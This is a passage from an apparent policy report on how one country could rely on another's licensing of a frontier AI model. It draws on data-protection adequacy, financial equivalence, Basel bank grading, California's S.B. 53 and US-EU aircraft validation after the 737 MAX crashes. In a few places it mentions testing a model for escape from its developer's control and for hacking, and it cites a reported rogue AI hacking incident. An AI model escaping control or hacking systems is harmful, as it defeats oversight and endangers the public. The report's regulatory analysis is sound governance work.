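| Data could count as anonymised while the company kept the means of re-identifying people | The company must destroy those means |

The Japanese regulator can enforce these rules as it enforces the law. Without that power, the rules could hardly have met the Court of Justice's requirement that protection work in practice. Japan's government also gave written assurances about how police and security agencies obtain data, and the regulator set up a procedure for Europeans to complain about those agencies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, still urged the Commission to monitor whether companies followed the rules. The Court has not ruled on whether the complaints procedure would satisfy Schrems II.

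The Japanese regulator could act quickly because the rules affected few people and did not need a new statute. But Japanese companies had to track which records came from Europe, and the rules did not benefit Japanese customers. In 2020 Japan's parliament extended some of the protections, including rights over data that companies soon delete, to everyone.

### Financial rules

EU financial law has no single equivalence test. A European Parliament resolution, adopted by 564 votes to 71, noted that each act has its own equivalence regime suited to its purpose, according to the parliamentary tracking site Parltrack. *EU equivalence decisions in financial services policy* (2017), a European Commission staff paper, counted about 15 acts with equivalence provisions and 212 decisions under them, covering 32 jurisdictions. Japan had 17 decisions, and the United States and Canada had 16 each.

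A country can be equivalent for one purpose and not for another. In 2017 the EU accepted Chinese accounting standards but not Chinese clearing houses, which stand between the buyer and seller of a financial contract and pay if either defaults. It had not yet accepted any country's rules on the prospectuses that companies publish when they sell shares. A narrow decision is easier to justify because officials need to examine only the relevant rules.

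EU equivalence decisions typically require that the foreign rules be legally binding, that authorities supervise and enforce them effectively, and that the rules achieve the same results as the EU's. The Commission's staff described this as a comparison of results and "not a word-for-word sameness of legal texts". The Commission kept that approach in a communication of July 2019. Its assessments "look at the outcomes" of foreign regulation and supervision while considering the risks of the foreign financial system, according to the briefing *Third country equivalence in EU banking and financial regulation*, which quotes the communication. Some acts add further conditions, such as controls on money laundering or similar recognition for European firms.

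A country that meets the criteria still has no right to an equivalence decision. The Commission may weigh the size of the foreign market, its links to the EU's, the risk that firms will use it to avoid EU rules, and the EU's wider foreign policy. Representatives of the member states then vote on the Commission's draft. The Commission can grant equivalence in part, for a limited time or on conditions. The Commission has far more freedom here than the Court of Justice allows it in privacy cases, where fundamental rights are at stake. That freedom makes it hard to predict how strict the test will be, and the staff paper acknowledges calls from foreign governments and industry for more transparency and consistency.

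The Commission gives the closest scrutiny to the countries that matter most to EU markets. The staff paper calls these countries "high-impact", meaning that many firms would use their equivalence, so a mistake in the assessment could threaten financial stability. Officials list the risks a country poses, then apply the criteria in proportion to them. A sharp rise in the EU's exposure to a country that already has a decision would normally lead to a new assessment.

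Two EU laws of 2019 made this approach more explicit, bringing the outcome test closer to a line-by-line one when the risk to the EU's financial system is greater. One requires a "detailed and granular assessment" of a country's rules when its investment firms' services are likely to be systemically important to the EU. The other requires a foreign clearing house that could endanger the EU's financial system to meet EU requirements directly. The clearing house can ask the EU's markets regulator to accept compliance with its home rules instead, but the regulator checks whether those rules satisfy the EU's.

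State B could scale its scrutiny in the same way, with a light check for a country whose developers have few customers in State B and a thorough one for the home country of its main supplier. But market share is a poorer guide to risk in AI than in finance, because a small developer's model could do great damage if it gave one person working instructions for a biological weapon. It would be better to base the level of scrutiny on what a country's models can do than on how much its developers sell.

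EU financial equivalence does less for individuals than the GDPR, since its main purpose is to protect the financial system. But a foreign investment firm that serves professional clients in the EU under an equivalence decision must offer to submit disputes to a court or arbitration tribunal in a member state. State B could likewise require Model M's developer to accept the jurisdiction of local courts, so that State B's residents would not have to depend on State A for a remedy.

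### Substituted compliance

The staff paper contrasts equivalence with "national treatment", in which foreign firms follow the same rules as domestic ones, and gives the United States as an example. It adds that US agencies can sometimes offer "substituted compliance". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, requires foreign banks that deal heavily with Americans in swaps, a type of derivative, to register with it. A registered dealer remains subject to US law but may meet particular US requirements by following a home-country rule that the CFTC has found comparable.

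In December 2013 the CFTC issued such findings for Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. For each subject, such as risk management or record-keeping, its staff judged whether the foreign rules achieved a comparable result. They accepted the foreign rules in full on some subjects and only in part on others. This method falls between the two tests because it covers as much as a line-by-line test but judges the rules by their results.

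The CFTC also adds requirements where a foreign rule falls short. When it accepted the EU's capital rules for French and German dealers in 2024, it required each to hold at least the equivalent of $20 million in the strongest form of capital. The EU's 2016 decision on American clearing houses under CFTC supervision likewise required their internal rules to include specific risk management measures.

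The CFTC's approach differs from EU equivalence mainly in enforcement. EU authorities usually rely on the foreign supervisor after a positive decision, but the CFTC keeps its power to examine dealers and can treat a breach of the home country's rule as a breach of the US rule it replaces. If State B took this approach, it could penalise Model M's developer for breaking State A's licence conditions, even if State A did nothing. State B would then need less assurance about how strictly State A punishes its own companies, but it would need enough information to discover breaches.

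### Grading bank rules

Bank regulators have a common scale for how much a difference matters, which EU financial law and the CFTC's method lack. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members are central banks and bank supervisors, sets minimum standards for large international banks. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and since 2012 teams of officials from other countries have checked the results under the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP).

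The Basel Committee's *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes a line-by-line comparison followed by an outcome test. One assessor flags every provision that does not clearly comply with the Basel text. A second removes the flagged items whose wording differs but whose result is the same. The assessed country explains the remaining gaps and supplies data on them, and the team then estimates how much each one matters.

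The main measure is the effect on banks' capital ratios. A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors do, and the ratio is this capital divided by the bank's assets, weighted for risk. An imaginary bank with €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10%. If its country exempts it from a Basel rule that would add €5 billion to its risk-weighted assets, its ratio stays at 10%, whereas under the Basel rule it would be 10 divided by 105, or about 9.5%. The exemption therefore makes the bank look about half a percentage point stronger than it is.

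Assessors make such estimates for a sample of banks that normally holds at least 60% of the country's relevant banking assets. Where they cannot estimate a figure, as with rules on how banks govern their risk models, they use judgment. They also consider whether a gap that is harmless now could become important within three years. Being stricter than Basel on one point does not offset a gap on another. The combined effect of the gaps determines the grade, both for each part of the rules and overall.

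| Grade | Combined effect of the gaps on financial stability or fair competition |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant ("materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standards |

The handbook also advises that the overall grade should normally be at most one step above the worst grade for any part. The EU's grades from December 2014 fit this advice, although the assessors used an earlier edition. According to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014), eight of 14 parts of the EU's rules were compliant, four were largely compliant and one was materially non-compliant. The remaining part, on the risk that the other party to a derivative fails to pay, was non-compliant because the EU exempted certain derivatives from a capital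 charge. The EU's overall grade was materially non-compliant, one step above non-compliant.

The United States did better, with an overall grade of largely compliant in the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* (2014). Of the 13 parts that applied, seven were compliant, four were largely compliant and two were materially non-compliant. The grades cover only the text of the rules, so they do not show that American banks were safer. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank review supervision and enforcement, which are outside the programme's scope.

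The Basel Committee could not fine the EU or close foreign markets to its banks, but Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, expected the EU to lose trust among investors and influence over future standards (*The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, 2014). The assessors listed 11 issues for the EU to consider. Leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament attacked the Basel Committee as lacking legitimacy. The European Commission welcomed the programme in its *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) and pointed out that the EU applied the standards to all 8,000 of its banks, though this wider coverage could not raise its grade.

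The poor grade did not bring the EU into full compliance. The EU reported on its follow-up in 2016 and 2017, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*, but in January 2024 S&P Global Ratings still considered that the EU had not fully resolved its divergence from Basel. The consultancy BDO describes exemptions from the derivatives charge that remain in force. The Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* puts publication of the next review of these capital rules in 2029, more than 14 years after the grade. A paper from the ECB, the euro area's central bank, offers some support for the EU's relaxed attitude. It estimates that most of the capital large banks must hold comes directly from Basel's minimum rules, and that the EU's departures from them have a more limited effect.

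Publishing grades seems to work better on countries that care more about them. The Basel Committee reported in 2014 that many assessed members had already amended their rules in response to findings. Part of the pressure comes before publication, because assessors take account of amendments made by a cut-off date, so a country can fix its gaps in time to receive a better grade.

For AI, the most useful part of RCAP is the requirement to explain how much each gap matters. The rest would be harder to copy. AI safety has no measure comparable to the capital ratio for banks, so assessors would depend much more on judgment. A review also takes about a year from start to publication, and State A might license several successors to Model M in that time.

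### California's equivalence clause

California has written an equivalence test into a frontier AI law. Section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code, part of S.B. 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The equivalence clause, in the text published by the legal website Counsel Stack, covers only this section and only federal rules. It would not let California accept State A's licence, or excuse a developer from publishing its safety framework.

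Under subdivision (h), the Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative way to comply. The designated text must set standards for reporting incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not provide for any report to California.

The developer may then declare to the Office that it will follow the federal rule. Subdivision (i) treats the developer as complying with the California section to the extent that it does so, and makes failure to follow the federal rule a violation of California law. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes the designation, which subdivision (j) requires once the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

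California's approach closely resembles substituted compliance. The Office does not have to establish that federal officials enforce their rule, because California can punish a breach itself. The Office can also designate guidance that is not binding under federal law, since the developer's declaration makes the guidance enforceable in California. An EU equivalence assessment would normally exclude such guidance because it is not binding.

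The section does not define "substantially equivalent". A federal rule with a 72-hour deadline would be stricter than California's on timing but might cover fewer kinds of incident, and the Office would have to decide whether the shorter deadline could make up for the narrower coverage. Basel assessors are not allowed to make this kind of trade-off. The wording suggests a comparison of requirements rather than results, although "substantially" leaves room for small differences.

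New York has a similar clause, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amended RAISE Act. New York's ordinary deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, so a federal deadline of 10 days could satisfy California's test but not New York's. Developers that choose to report under federal rules must also send New York copies of their reports at the same time. California's clause doesn't require this, so its officials could miss incidents that they would otherwise have heard about.

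California does not appear to have designated any federal rule. The reporting page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the state's emergency office (Cal OES), listed none in May 2026, though that is not conclusive. The unpublished federal testing framework would be a weak candidate because it concerns access to models before release.

A more basic problem is that a foreign or federal rule can match California's and still miss serious incidents. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that S.B. 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that state senator Scott Wiener considered the law's narrow scope a mistake. A federal rule copied word for word from S.B. 53 would pass the equivalence test and still not cover that incident. Ziosi, Singer and others (2026) concluded in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie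 Endowment report, that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

California may soon raise its own standard. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that an executive order of 18 September told state agencies to develop safety regulations. The governor asked for recommendations on wider incident reporting, compulsory independent verification and emergency shutdown, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). If legislators widened the reporting duty, an unchanged federal rule might no longer be equivalent, and the Office would then have to revoke its designation. State B could avoid some disruption by giving State A a fixed period to catch up whenever State B changes its own rules.

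### The tests applied to States A and B

Differences between real AI laws can show how the two tests would work on Model M. Suppose that State A, like California and New York, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while State B's threshold is 10²⁵, like the EU's. Model M took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. State A requires incident reports within 72 hours, as New York will, and State B allows 15 days, as California does. State A's authority accepts the developer's own assessment of the risk that a model might escape its control, while State B requires an independent tester.

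| Difference | Line-by-line test | Outcome test | Supplementary rule that could close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold: 10²⁶ in State A, 10²⁵ in State B | State A fails | No effect on Model M, which is above both | State A reviews any model above 10²⁵ that its developer wants to sell in State B |
| Incident reports: 72 hours in State A, 15 days in State B | State A passes, as the stricter | State A passes only if State B hears about incidents too | The developer sends State B a copy of each report when it files it |
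| Loss of control: self-assessment in State A, independent testing in State B | State A fails | State A fails unless its authority effectively checks developers' assessments | An independent tester assesses this danger before Model M goes on sale in State B |
| Complaints: State A hears only its own residents | State A fails if State B's law gives everyone a right to complain | State A fails for people harmed in State B | The developer accepts the jurisdiction of State B's courts |

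How much the threshold matters depends on what State B has agreed to accept. If it accepts individual licences, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations has no licence from State A and must apply to State B for one. If State B has instead accepted State A's whole regime, that model could enter without a review in either country. Under the line-by-line test, the gap would count as equally serious in both cases, although only the second exposes State B to an unreviewed model.

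The deadline for incident reports looks different when State A judges State B's rules instead. State B's 15 days is five times State A's limit, so State B fails a line-by-line comparison. Under an outcome test, State A would have to decide what the reports are for. Fifteen days may be soon enough for improving next year's safety standards, but it is far too late for warning hospitals about an attack in progress. California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life would reduce the difference in the worst cases, but it would not cover an attack that only steals money or data.

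Self-assessment is the hardest gap to excuse. According to the California Assembly's analysis of S.B. 53, the bill set no particular standard for safety disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Two countries with identical duties of this kind would pass a line-by-line comparison even if developers in one ran months of tests and developers in the other wrote a few paragraphs. State B would need to read some of the assessments to see the difference. Under the reasoning in the first Schrems case, it would also want proof that State A's officials could detect a false one.

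State B should probably apply an outcome test to most of State A's regime and require an exact match on only a few points. These would include which dangers need independent testing, and State B's right to receive incident reports and the evidence behind a licence. Without those, State B could not tell whether the outcome test had given the right answer. State A could choose its own methods for most other matters, such as how developers organise their safety teams.

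Supplementary rules would work less well for some AI requirements than they did for Japanese data. A Japanese company can label European records and handle them separately, and Model M's developer could send extra reports to State B or monitor its customers there more closely. But the developer trains Model M once, so if State B required developers to remove certain biology papers from the training data, the developer would have to train a separate version for State B or change Model M for everyone. Stricter security would also have to cover every copy of the weights, because a thief who steals them from a data centre in State A can use them against people in State B.

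A supplementary rule also depends on an authority that can enforce it. State B could check this by asking State A for its enforcement record, including how often it inspected licensed developers and what happened to the last one that reported an incident late. If State A's regime were only a few months old, it would have little record, so State B could grant recognition for a year and decide again when there was more evidence. The EU has sometimes recognised foreign audit rules for a limited period in this way.

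## Dividing the checks between two authorities: the aviation model

Even if State B recognised State A's licence for only a year, it would have to decide how much of the review of Model M to redo. Aviation authorities face the same decision whenever a manufacturer sells a new airliner abroad. In a shortened review called validation, the importing country's authority examines selected points of the design and relies on the manufacturer's home authority for the rest.

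### Why the Chicago Convention is not enough

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires states to accept certificates of airworthiness and pilots' licences issued by the state where an aircraft is registered, provided they meet the international minimum. Sofema Aviation Services' *Article 33 of the Chicago Convention* explains that the aim is to spare aircraft and pilots from needing a new certificate in every country they fly into or over. Recognition still depends on the registering state meeting its responsibilities, which is why the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can downgrade a country whose supervision of airlines it finds inadequate.

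When an American airline buys a French-built Airbus and puts it on the American register, the United States becomes the state of registration and must issue the certificate of airworthiness itself. This certificate confirms that one particular aircraft matches an approved design and is fit to fly, so the United States first needs to know that the design is safe. A type certificate approves the design. Article 33 of the Convention obliges states to honour certificates of airworthiness for visiting aircraft, but the Convention does not oblige them to accept a foreign type certificate for aircraft joining their own registers.

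An AI treaty modelled on Article 33 would have the same limit. An engineer from State A who uses Model M through her home account while visiting State B for a week is like the visiting aircraft, and State B could allow her use under a general rule. A developer that sells Model M to State B's hospitals is asking for something closer to a place on the register.

Governments deal with new aircraft designs through bilateral agreements. The FAA signs these only with countries that already have an aircraft industry, according to *FAA, EASA Publish TIP 7 & Update AIR Contacts* by ARSA, a trade association for repair companies. A country that only buys aircraft can accept foreign design approvals unilaterally, but it has none to offer in return. Most countries would be in that position with frontier AI. An aviation-style agreement would suit the few states that have both leading developers and an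 authority able to test their models.

### Who checks what between the United States and the EU

The agreement between the United States and the EU has been in force since 2011. Under Article 4, in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Consolidated Version of the Agreement Between the USA and the EU* (2025), each side accepts the other's approvals and findings that a design complies with the rules, but not the other's rules. When Boeing wants to sell an airliner in Europe, FAA engineers check most of the design against both European and American requirements, and EASA relies on their findings.

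EASA mainly needs to know whether American engineers can apply European rules competently. Unlike officials making an equivalence decision, it does not have to compare the two sets of rules. If States A and B worked this way, State A would test Model M against both countries' limits. State A could still license the model, which broke into four practice networks, but it could not tell State B that the model met State B's limit of two.

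FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* contains the working details. The current version took effect in November 2023, and the two agencies amended it in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page. The manufacturer's home authority is the certifying authority, and the importing side's authority is the validating authority. For example, the FAA certifies Boeing's aircraft and EASA validates them, and the roles are reversed for Airbus. Each approval takes one of three routes.

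| Route | What it covers | What the validating authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, repair designs, equipment built to a common standard, and routine changes that need no new certificate | Nothing, because the home authority's approval is enough |
| Streamlined validation | Routine changes that need a new or revised certificate, and most new piston engines and propellers | Issues its own certificate without a technical review |
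| Technical validation | New aircraft types, and changes that are novel or touch a listed safety concern | Examines selected points and relies on the home authority for the rest |

For streamlined validation, EASA's *FAQ n.44038* gives the validating authority 15 working days from a complete application to approve a design change and 20 to approve a new type.

A major design change goes to technical validation if it meets any one of ten criteria. These include technology that is new to the validating authority, existing technology used in a way that calls its underlying assumptions into question, a new method of showing compliance, and an exemption from the rules. Technology counts as new only if the authority as a whole has never dealt with it, so a European engineer cannot reopen a matter merely because it is new to her.

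The manufacturer proposes the category for each change, and the home authority confirms it. The validating authority must then use that category, and if it disagrees, it can only flag the case for a later audit. EASA therefore depends on the FAA's judgment both for the findings and for whether EASA may review them.

In a technical validation of a Boeing aircraft, the FAA sends EASA a description of the design, the standards it applied, the unusual features and any exemptions. EASA's team meets the manufacturer to understand the design and writes a work plan listing the points it will examine. Each point must fall within the ten criteria, and the FAA is expected to object to any that does not. EASA staff need a reason and a manager's approval to read a test report. The reason might be that the issue is new and requires judgment, or that a similar design has been involved in an accident. The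 FAA decides compliance on EASA's behalf for everything outside the plan. The FAA then certifies that the aircraft meets EASA's requirements, and EASA issues its own certificate.

Each authority must also publish a list of "safety emphasis items", the points it may examine on any product of a given class. An authority can list a subject if the two sides interpret a rule differently, if it has little experience of a new standard, if accident data point to a risk, or if it is already acting on a known danger. In December 2025, EASA added items on multicore processors and system safety requirements to its list for large American aeroplanes, and removed two on off-the-shelf electronic components (EASA, 2025). The FAA keeps a corresponding list for European aeroplanes. The lists let manufacturers prepare for questions in advance, and the procedures direct both agencies to shorten them by bringing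 their rules closer together.

Validation can start after the home authority has finished its work or run alongside it. If EASA waits, it may demand changes to an aircraft that Boeing has already finished designing. If it starts early, the two agencies can agree on a single set of requirements, and one can make findings for both. In the AI equivalent, State B's specialists would join State A's tests before Model M has a licence.

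### Audits, boards and emergency powers

Because EASA does not review most American approvals, it audits a sample of them afterwards, as the FAA does with European ones. Each year the home authority lists the approvals that the other side accepted without review. The other side picks some, asks for the files, and can follow up with a visit. The results help the agencies revise the lists and train their staff. An audit cannot reopen an old certificate unless it reveals an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules.

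A Certification Oversight Board of managers from both agencies reviews the system every year. It looks at the number of projects, the hours the validating authority spent on them, the time each approval took, and the flight-test hours. These measures reflect the agencies' stated aim of reducing the validating authority's involvement. They don't include the dangers that validation caught or missed, so managers could see approvals getting faster without learning whether the checks were getting worse. If State B adopted the model, it should also record what its own checks found that State A's had not.

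Disputes go up through the managers to a board below the Bilateral Oversight Board. On the higher board, the FAA and the European Commission have one vote each and decide by consensus. Each agency has the final say on what its own rules mean. Each must tell the other about important changes to its system, such as giving manufacturers more power to approve their own work. Each must also help the other gain access to the companies it regulates.

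Each side keeps the power to protect its own public. Under Article 15, either may act immediately on a safety problem and inform the other within 15 days. For less urgent disagreements, Article 18 lets either side stop accepting the disputed findings on 30 days' notice if consultations fail, while earlier approvals remain valid. State B would need both powers, because it could wait a month over a dispute about test methods but would have to act immediately if a model were helping someone attack hospitals.

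### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

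The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents a review the FAA commissioned from 28 specialists on its own staff, at NASA and at the aviation authorities of nine other jurisdictions, including China and the EU. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. On the 737 MAX, it initially delegated to Boeing the acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans, and it delegated more as the project went on. At first it kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, but it later delegated those too.

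About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. The reviewers concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, though they did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. They also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

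Boeing designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds after flight tests showed that the aircraft's handling near a stall was unacceptable. Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe the extension. Information about MCAS was scattered across several documents and reached separate groups in the FAA, so nobody there had complete information. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) emphasized Boeing's failure to brief regulators adequately. Removing MCAS from the draft pilots' manual also left the FAA's training specialists without a full understanding of it.

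Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the tail surface by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move just over one degree in that time, which Boeing thought pilots could easily correct. The reviewers found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind this assumption, and NASA had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to emergencies they were expecting. The reviewers believed that the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded a separate analysis if they had fully understood MCAS, because it used the tail surface in a new way. That analysis would probably have exposed the danger.

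Foreign authorities had accepted most of this work without repeating it. EASA approved the first version of the aircraft on 27 March 2017, 19 days after the FAA. Under Article 4 of the agreement, a finding by a Boeing employee acting for the FAA has the same validity as a finding by the FAA itself, so EASA was also relying on 1,500 people it did not supervise. EASA's engineers came close to the problem in 2016, when they noted in a certification document that in some conditions pilots might have to turn a wheel by hand because the electric switches could not adjust the tail surface far enough. EASA accepted this on the basis that training would cover it. No foreign authority required a change to MCAS before the crashes.

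After the Ethiopian crash, foreign authorities grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. China and Indonesia did so on 11 March, the same day the FAA told other authorities that the aircraft was airworthy. On 12 March Singapore and Australia suspended flights, the United Kingdom and several other European countries followed, and EASA then suspended them throughout the EU. That evening the FAA's acting head said there was no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada banned it on 13 March, and the FAA grounded it a few hours later.

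The early movers had less data than the FAA, but they decided it was enough that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months in similar circumstances. By grounding the aircraft, the FAA would have been admitting its own mistake about one of the country's largest exporters. State A would be in the same position if Model M caused harm abroad, which is a strong reason for State B not to make its emergency powers depend on State A's agreement.

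EASA also refused to rely on the FAA for the aircraft's return. In 2019 it said that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself, carry out its own wider review, and clear the aircraft only once investigators sufficiently understood both accidents and pilots had received adequate training. Its pilots flew their own tests in Canada in September 2020. The FAA cleared the aircraft on 18 November 2020, EASA on 27 January 2021, and China in December 2021.

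Some of EASA's conditions differed from the FAA's. EASA let pilots disconnect the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, if a false alarm was distracting them. It also barred them from using the autopilot for certain precision landings. Boeing agreed to develop another way of checking the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, since faulty readings of that angle had triggered MCAS. The extra ten weeks were a modest delay for these changes after a 20-month grounding, although airlines had to follow different procedures in different places.

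### How validation has tightened

Before the crashes, the United States and the EU were moving towards less checking. In September 2017 the agencies signed a revision that let each accept more of the other's approvals without technical involvement (AviTrader, *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement*, 2017). The written procedures still aim for less checking, and most of the tightening has come from how authorities use their powers on particular aircraft.

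The FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, in October 2026 (Ryan 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). European and Canadian officials were still reviewing it in early December, whereas EASA had needed 19 days for the first version. Canadian officials had been flying their own tests near Seattle and expected to finish in early 2027 (Johnsson and Slutsken 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*). The aircraft includes safety features that the Canadian regulator had demanded. The FAA's approval also triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet, so foreign demands have helped to change aircraft that the FAA had already approved. Closer validation can also cause friction, as when the United States threatened in 2026 to withdraw approval from Canadian aircraft.

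The United States has also changed its own rules. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to give the FAA fuller information about safety-critical systems and gave the agency more control over which company employees could act on its behalf. The joint review had urged the FAA to speed up an update to its system safety rule that an advisory group had recommended in 2001, and the FAA adopted a new rule in 2024.

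Delegation continues. In July 2026, Funk (2026) reported in *Boeing to be allowed to resume certifying airworthiness of its planes* that the FAA would restore Boeing's power to certify individual aircraft leaving the factory. This raises fewer doubts than letting Boeing judge a new design, because it concerns only individual aircraft, but foreign authorities will again rely on the manufacturer's checks.

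AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the joint review as a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among regulators. The effect on validation seems to have outlasted the grounding, since authorities that once accepted the FAA's findings on flight controls now want to see the evidence.

### When a second check pays

Closer validation costs money and time, so State B should use it where it is likely to prevent the most harm. A rough estimate needs four numbers. Let p be the chance that a model submitted for approval is dangerous, m the chance that State A misses the danger, d the chance that State B then catches it, and H the harm it would do in State B. The expected harm that State B's check prevents is

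p × m × d × H

Suppose that 2% of submitted models are dangerous and State A misses 20% of those. State A then misses four dangerous models in every 1,000 submitted. If State B catches half of them, its check stops two. If each of those two would have caused $10 billion in harm, State B's check is worth an average of $20 million per submitted model.

If State B only repeats State A's tests, it will probably miss what State A missed, so d might fall to 10% and the check would be worth only $4 million. If the review cost State B $5 million, including the delay, it would be worth doing only in the first case. With these figures, d has to exceed 12.5% for the review to pay for itself.

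These values are invented, and nobody has good estimates of p or H for frontier models. The comparison between the two kinds of check is more reliable than either total, because p, m and H are the same in both. A check that catches 50% of missed dangers is worth five times as much as one that catches 10%, whatever the size of the harm. State B therefore gains most from using different testers, different methods or information that State A did not have. A European engineer who had read only Boeing's scattered descriptions of MCAS would probably have missed the same problem the FAA did.

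State B should also be careful about guessing m from State A's reputation, because the chance of a miss varies within a single review. When the joint review began, the United States had lost only one airline passenger in a fatal accident in more than ten years, and a foreign authority could reasonably have thought that the FAA missed very little. That was probably true of most of the aircraft, but not of MCAS, which Boeing had largely assessed itself. State B can estimate the chance of a miss better if it knows who did each part of the work, how many people State A assigned to supervise them, and what changed afterwards.

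H should include only the harm that State B can prevent by refusing approval. A grounded aircraft cannot crash in the country that grounded it, but if Model M is on sale in State A, a criminal there can use it against a hospital in State B. If refusal prevented only a quarter of the harm, the $20 million check would be worth $5 million. It would be worth more if State B shared its findings and State A then withdrew the model, since that would protect people in both countries. Any agreement should therefore oblige State A to respond when State B reports a danger.

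The calculation also omits some effects. State B might wrongly refuse a safe model and deprive its hospitals of a useful tool. Its checks might make officials in State A more careful, because they would know that competent reviewers would read their work, or less careful, if they came to assume that State B would catch their mistakes.

### Dividing the checks on Model M

State B can apply the formula to each danger separately. State A never tested whether Model M could manipulate voters, so it would miss every model with that danger (m = 100%). If 2% of models were dangerous in this way, State B's test caught half of them, and each one would cause $1 billion in harm, the test would be worth $10 million. That is more than the $4 million State B would gain from repeating State A's tests for a danger ten times as harmful.

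| Check on Model M | What State B does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of voters | Runs a full test | State A did not test for it |
| Escape from the developer's control | Has an independent tester assess it | State A relied on the developer's own assessment |
| Help with biological weapons | Reads State A's full results and adds a few tests of a different kind | The harm could be so large that even a rare miss matters |
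| Safeguards in State B's languages | Tests them | State A had little reason to check them |
| Hacking ability | Accepts State A's findings | State A's specialists tested it directly, and repeating the tests would add little |
| Protection of the model's weights | Accepts State A's findings and sends an observer when State A next tests the security | State A can send people to the developer's offices |
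| Record-keeping and incident procedures | Accepts State A's findings and audits a sample each year | Mistakes are easier to correct later |

State B should publish the points it intends to check, as EASA does, so that the developer can prepare and State A can see which parts of its review State B considers weak. If State A began testing well for voter manipulation, State B could drop the subject from its list. But State B should not limit itself strictly to the list. MCAS was dangerous partly because the FAA's specialists had not recognised it as novel, and an authority that may examine only the novelties its partner has identified would miss the same kind of problem. State B could keep the right to check a few unlisted points on each model without having to justify them to State A.

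### Which updates should reopen the review

The rules on design changes would need more adjustment. A major aircraft certification can take about five years, but Model M's developer might change the model several times in a month. Even streamlined validation, which takes 15 working days, would last longer than the gap between many updates.

Most updates could follow the acceptance route. If the developer fixed a fault in the billing page or made the model answer faster, it would record the change, and State B would audit a sample later. An update involving a moderate amount of extra training could take the streamlined route, in which State A reruns a short set of agreed tests and confirms to State B that the results have not changed by more than a set margin.

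Other updates should bring State B's specialists back, including training that clearly raises the model's scores on hacking or biology, the removal or weakening of a safeguard, and any change that affects a point on State B's list. Publishing the weights should always bring them back, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A serious incident should too, even if the developer has changed nothing, because it would show that the earlier tests had missed something.

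New powers for an unchanged model are easier to overlook. Suppose Model M can at first only answer questions. The developer then lets it search the web, later run programs, and finally make payments without asking. The underlying model might be identical throughout, and each step might look minor on its own. MCAS went through a similar expansion. The joint reviewers found that the American rules on changed aircraft adequately covered separate changes but not their cumulative effect or interactions. State B should therefore compare each update with the last version it reviewed in full. Otherwise, many small changes could add up to a large one without reopening the review.

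State B would also need a say in how updates are classified. In aviation, the home authority's classification stands until an audit, which may come long after the change is in service. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can restore the previous version within hours, which limits the danger of a late audit. State B could therefore accept State A's classification of ordinary updates and require the developer to keep the previous version ready. State B should have a few days before release to object to updates that give the model new capabilities or that the developer cannot reverse.

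## Whether one country's AI test results can be relied on in another

State B planned to accept State A's findings on Model M's hacking ability without repeating the tests. This makes sense only if State B's own specialists would have reached much the same result. State B needs five things before it can assume this, and a report could look thorough yet lack any of them.

| What State B needs | How the file on Model M could fall short |
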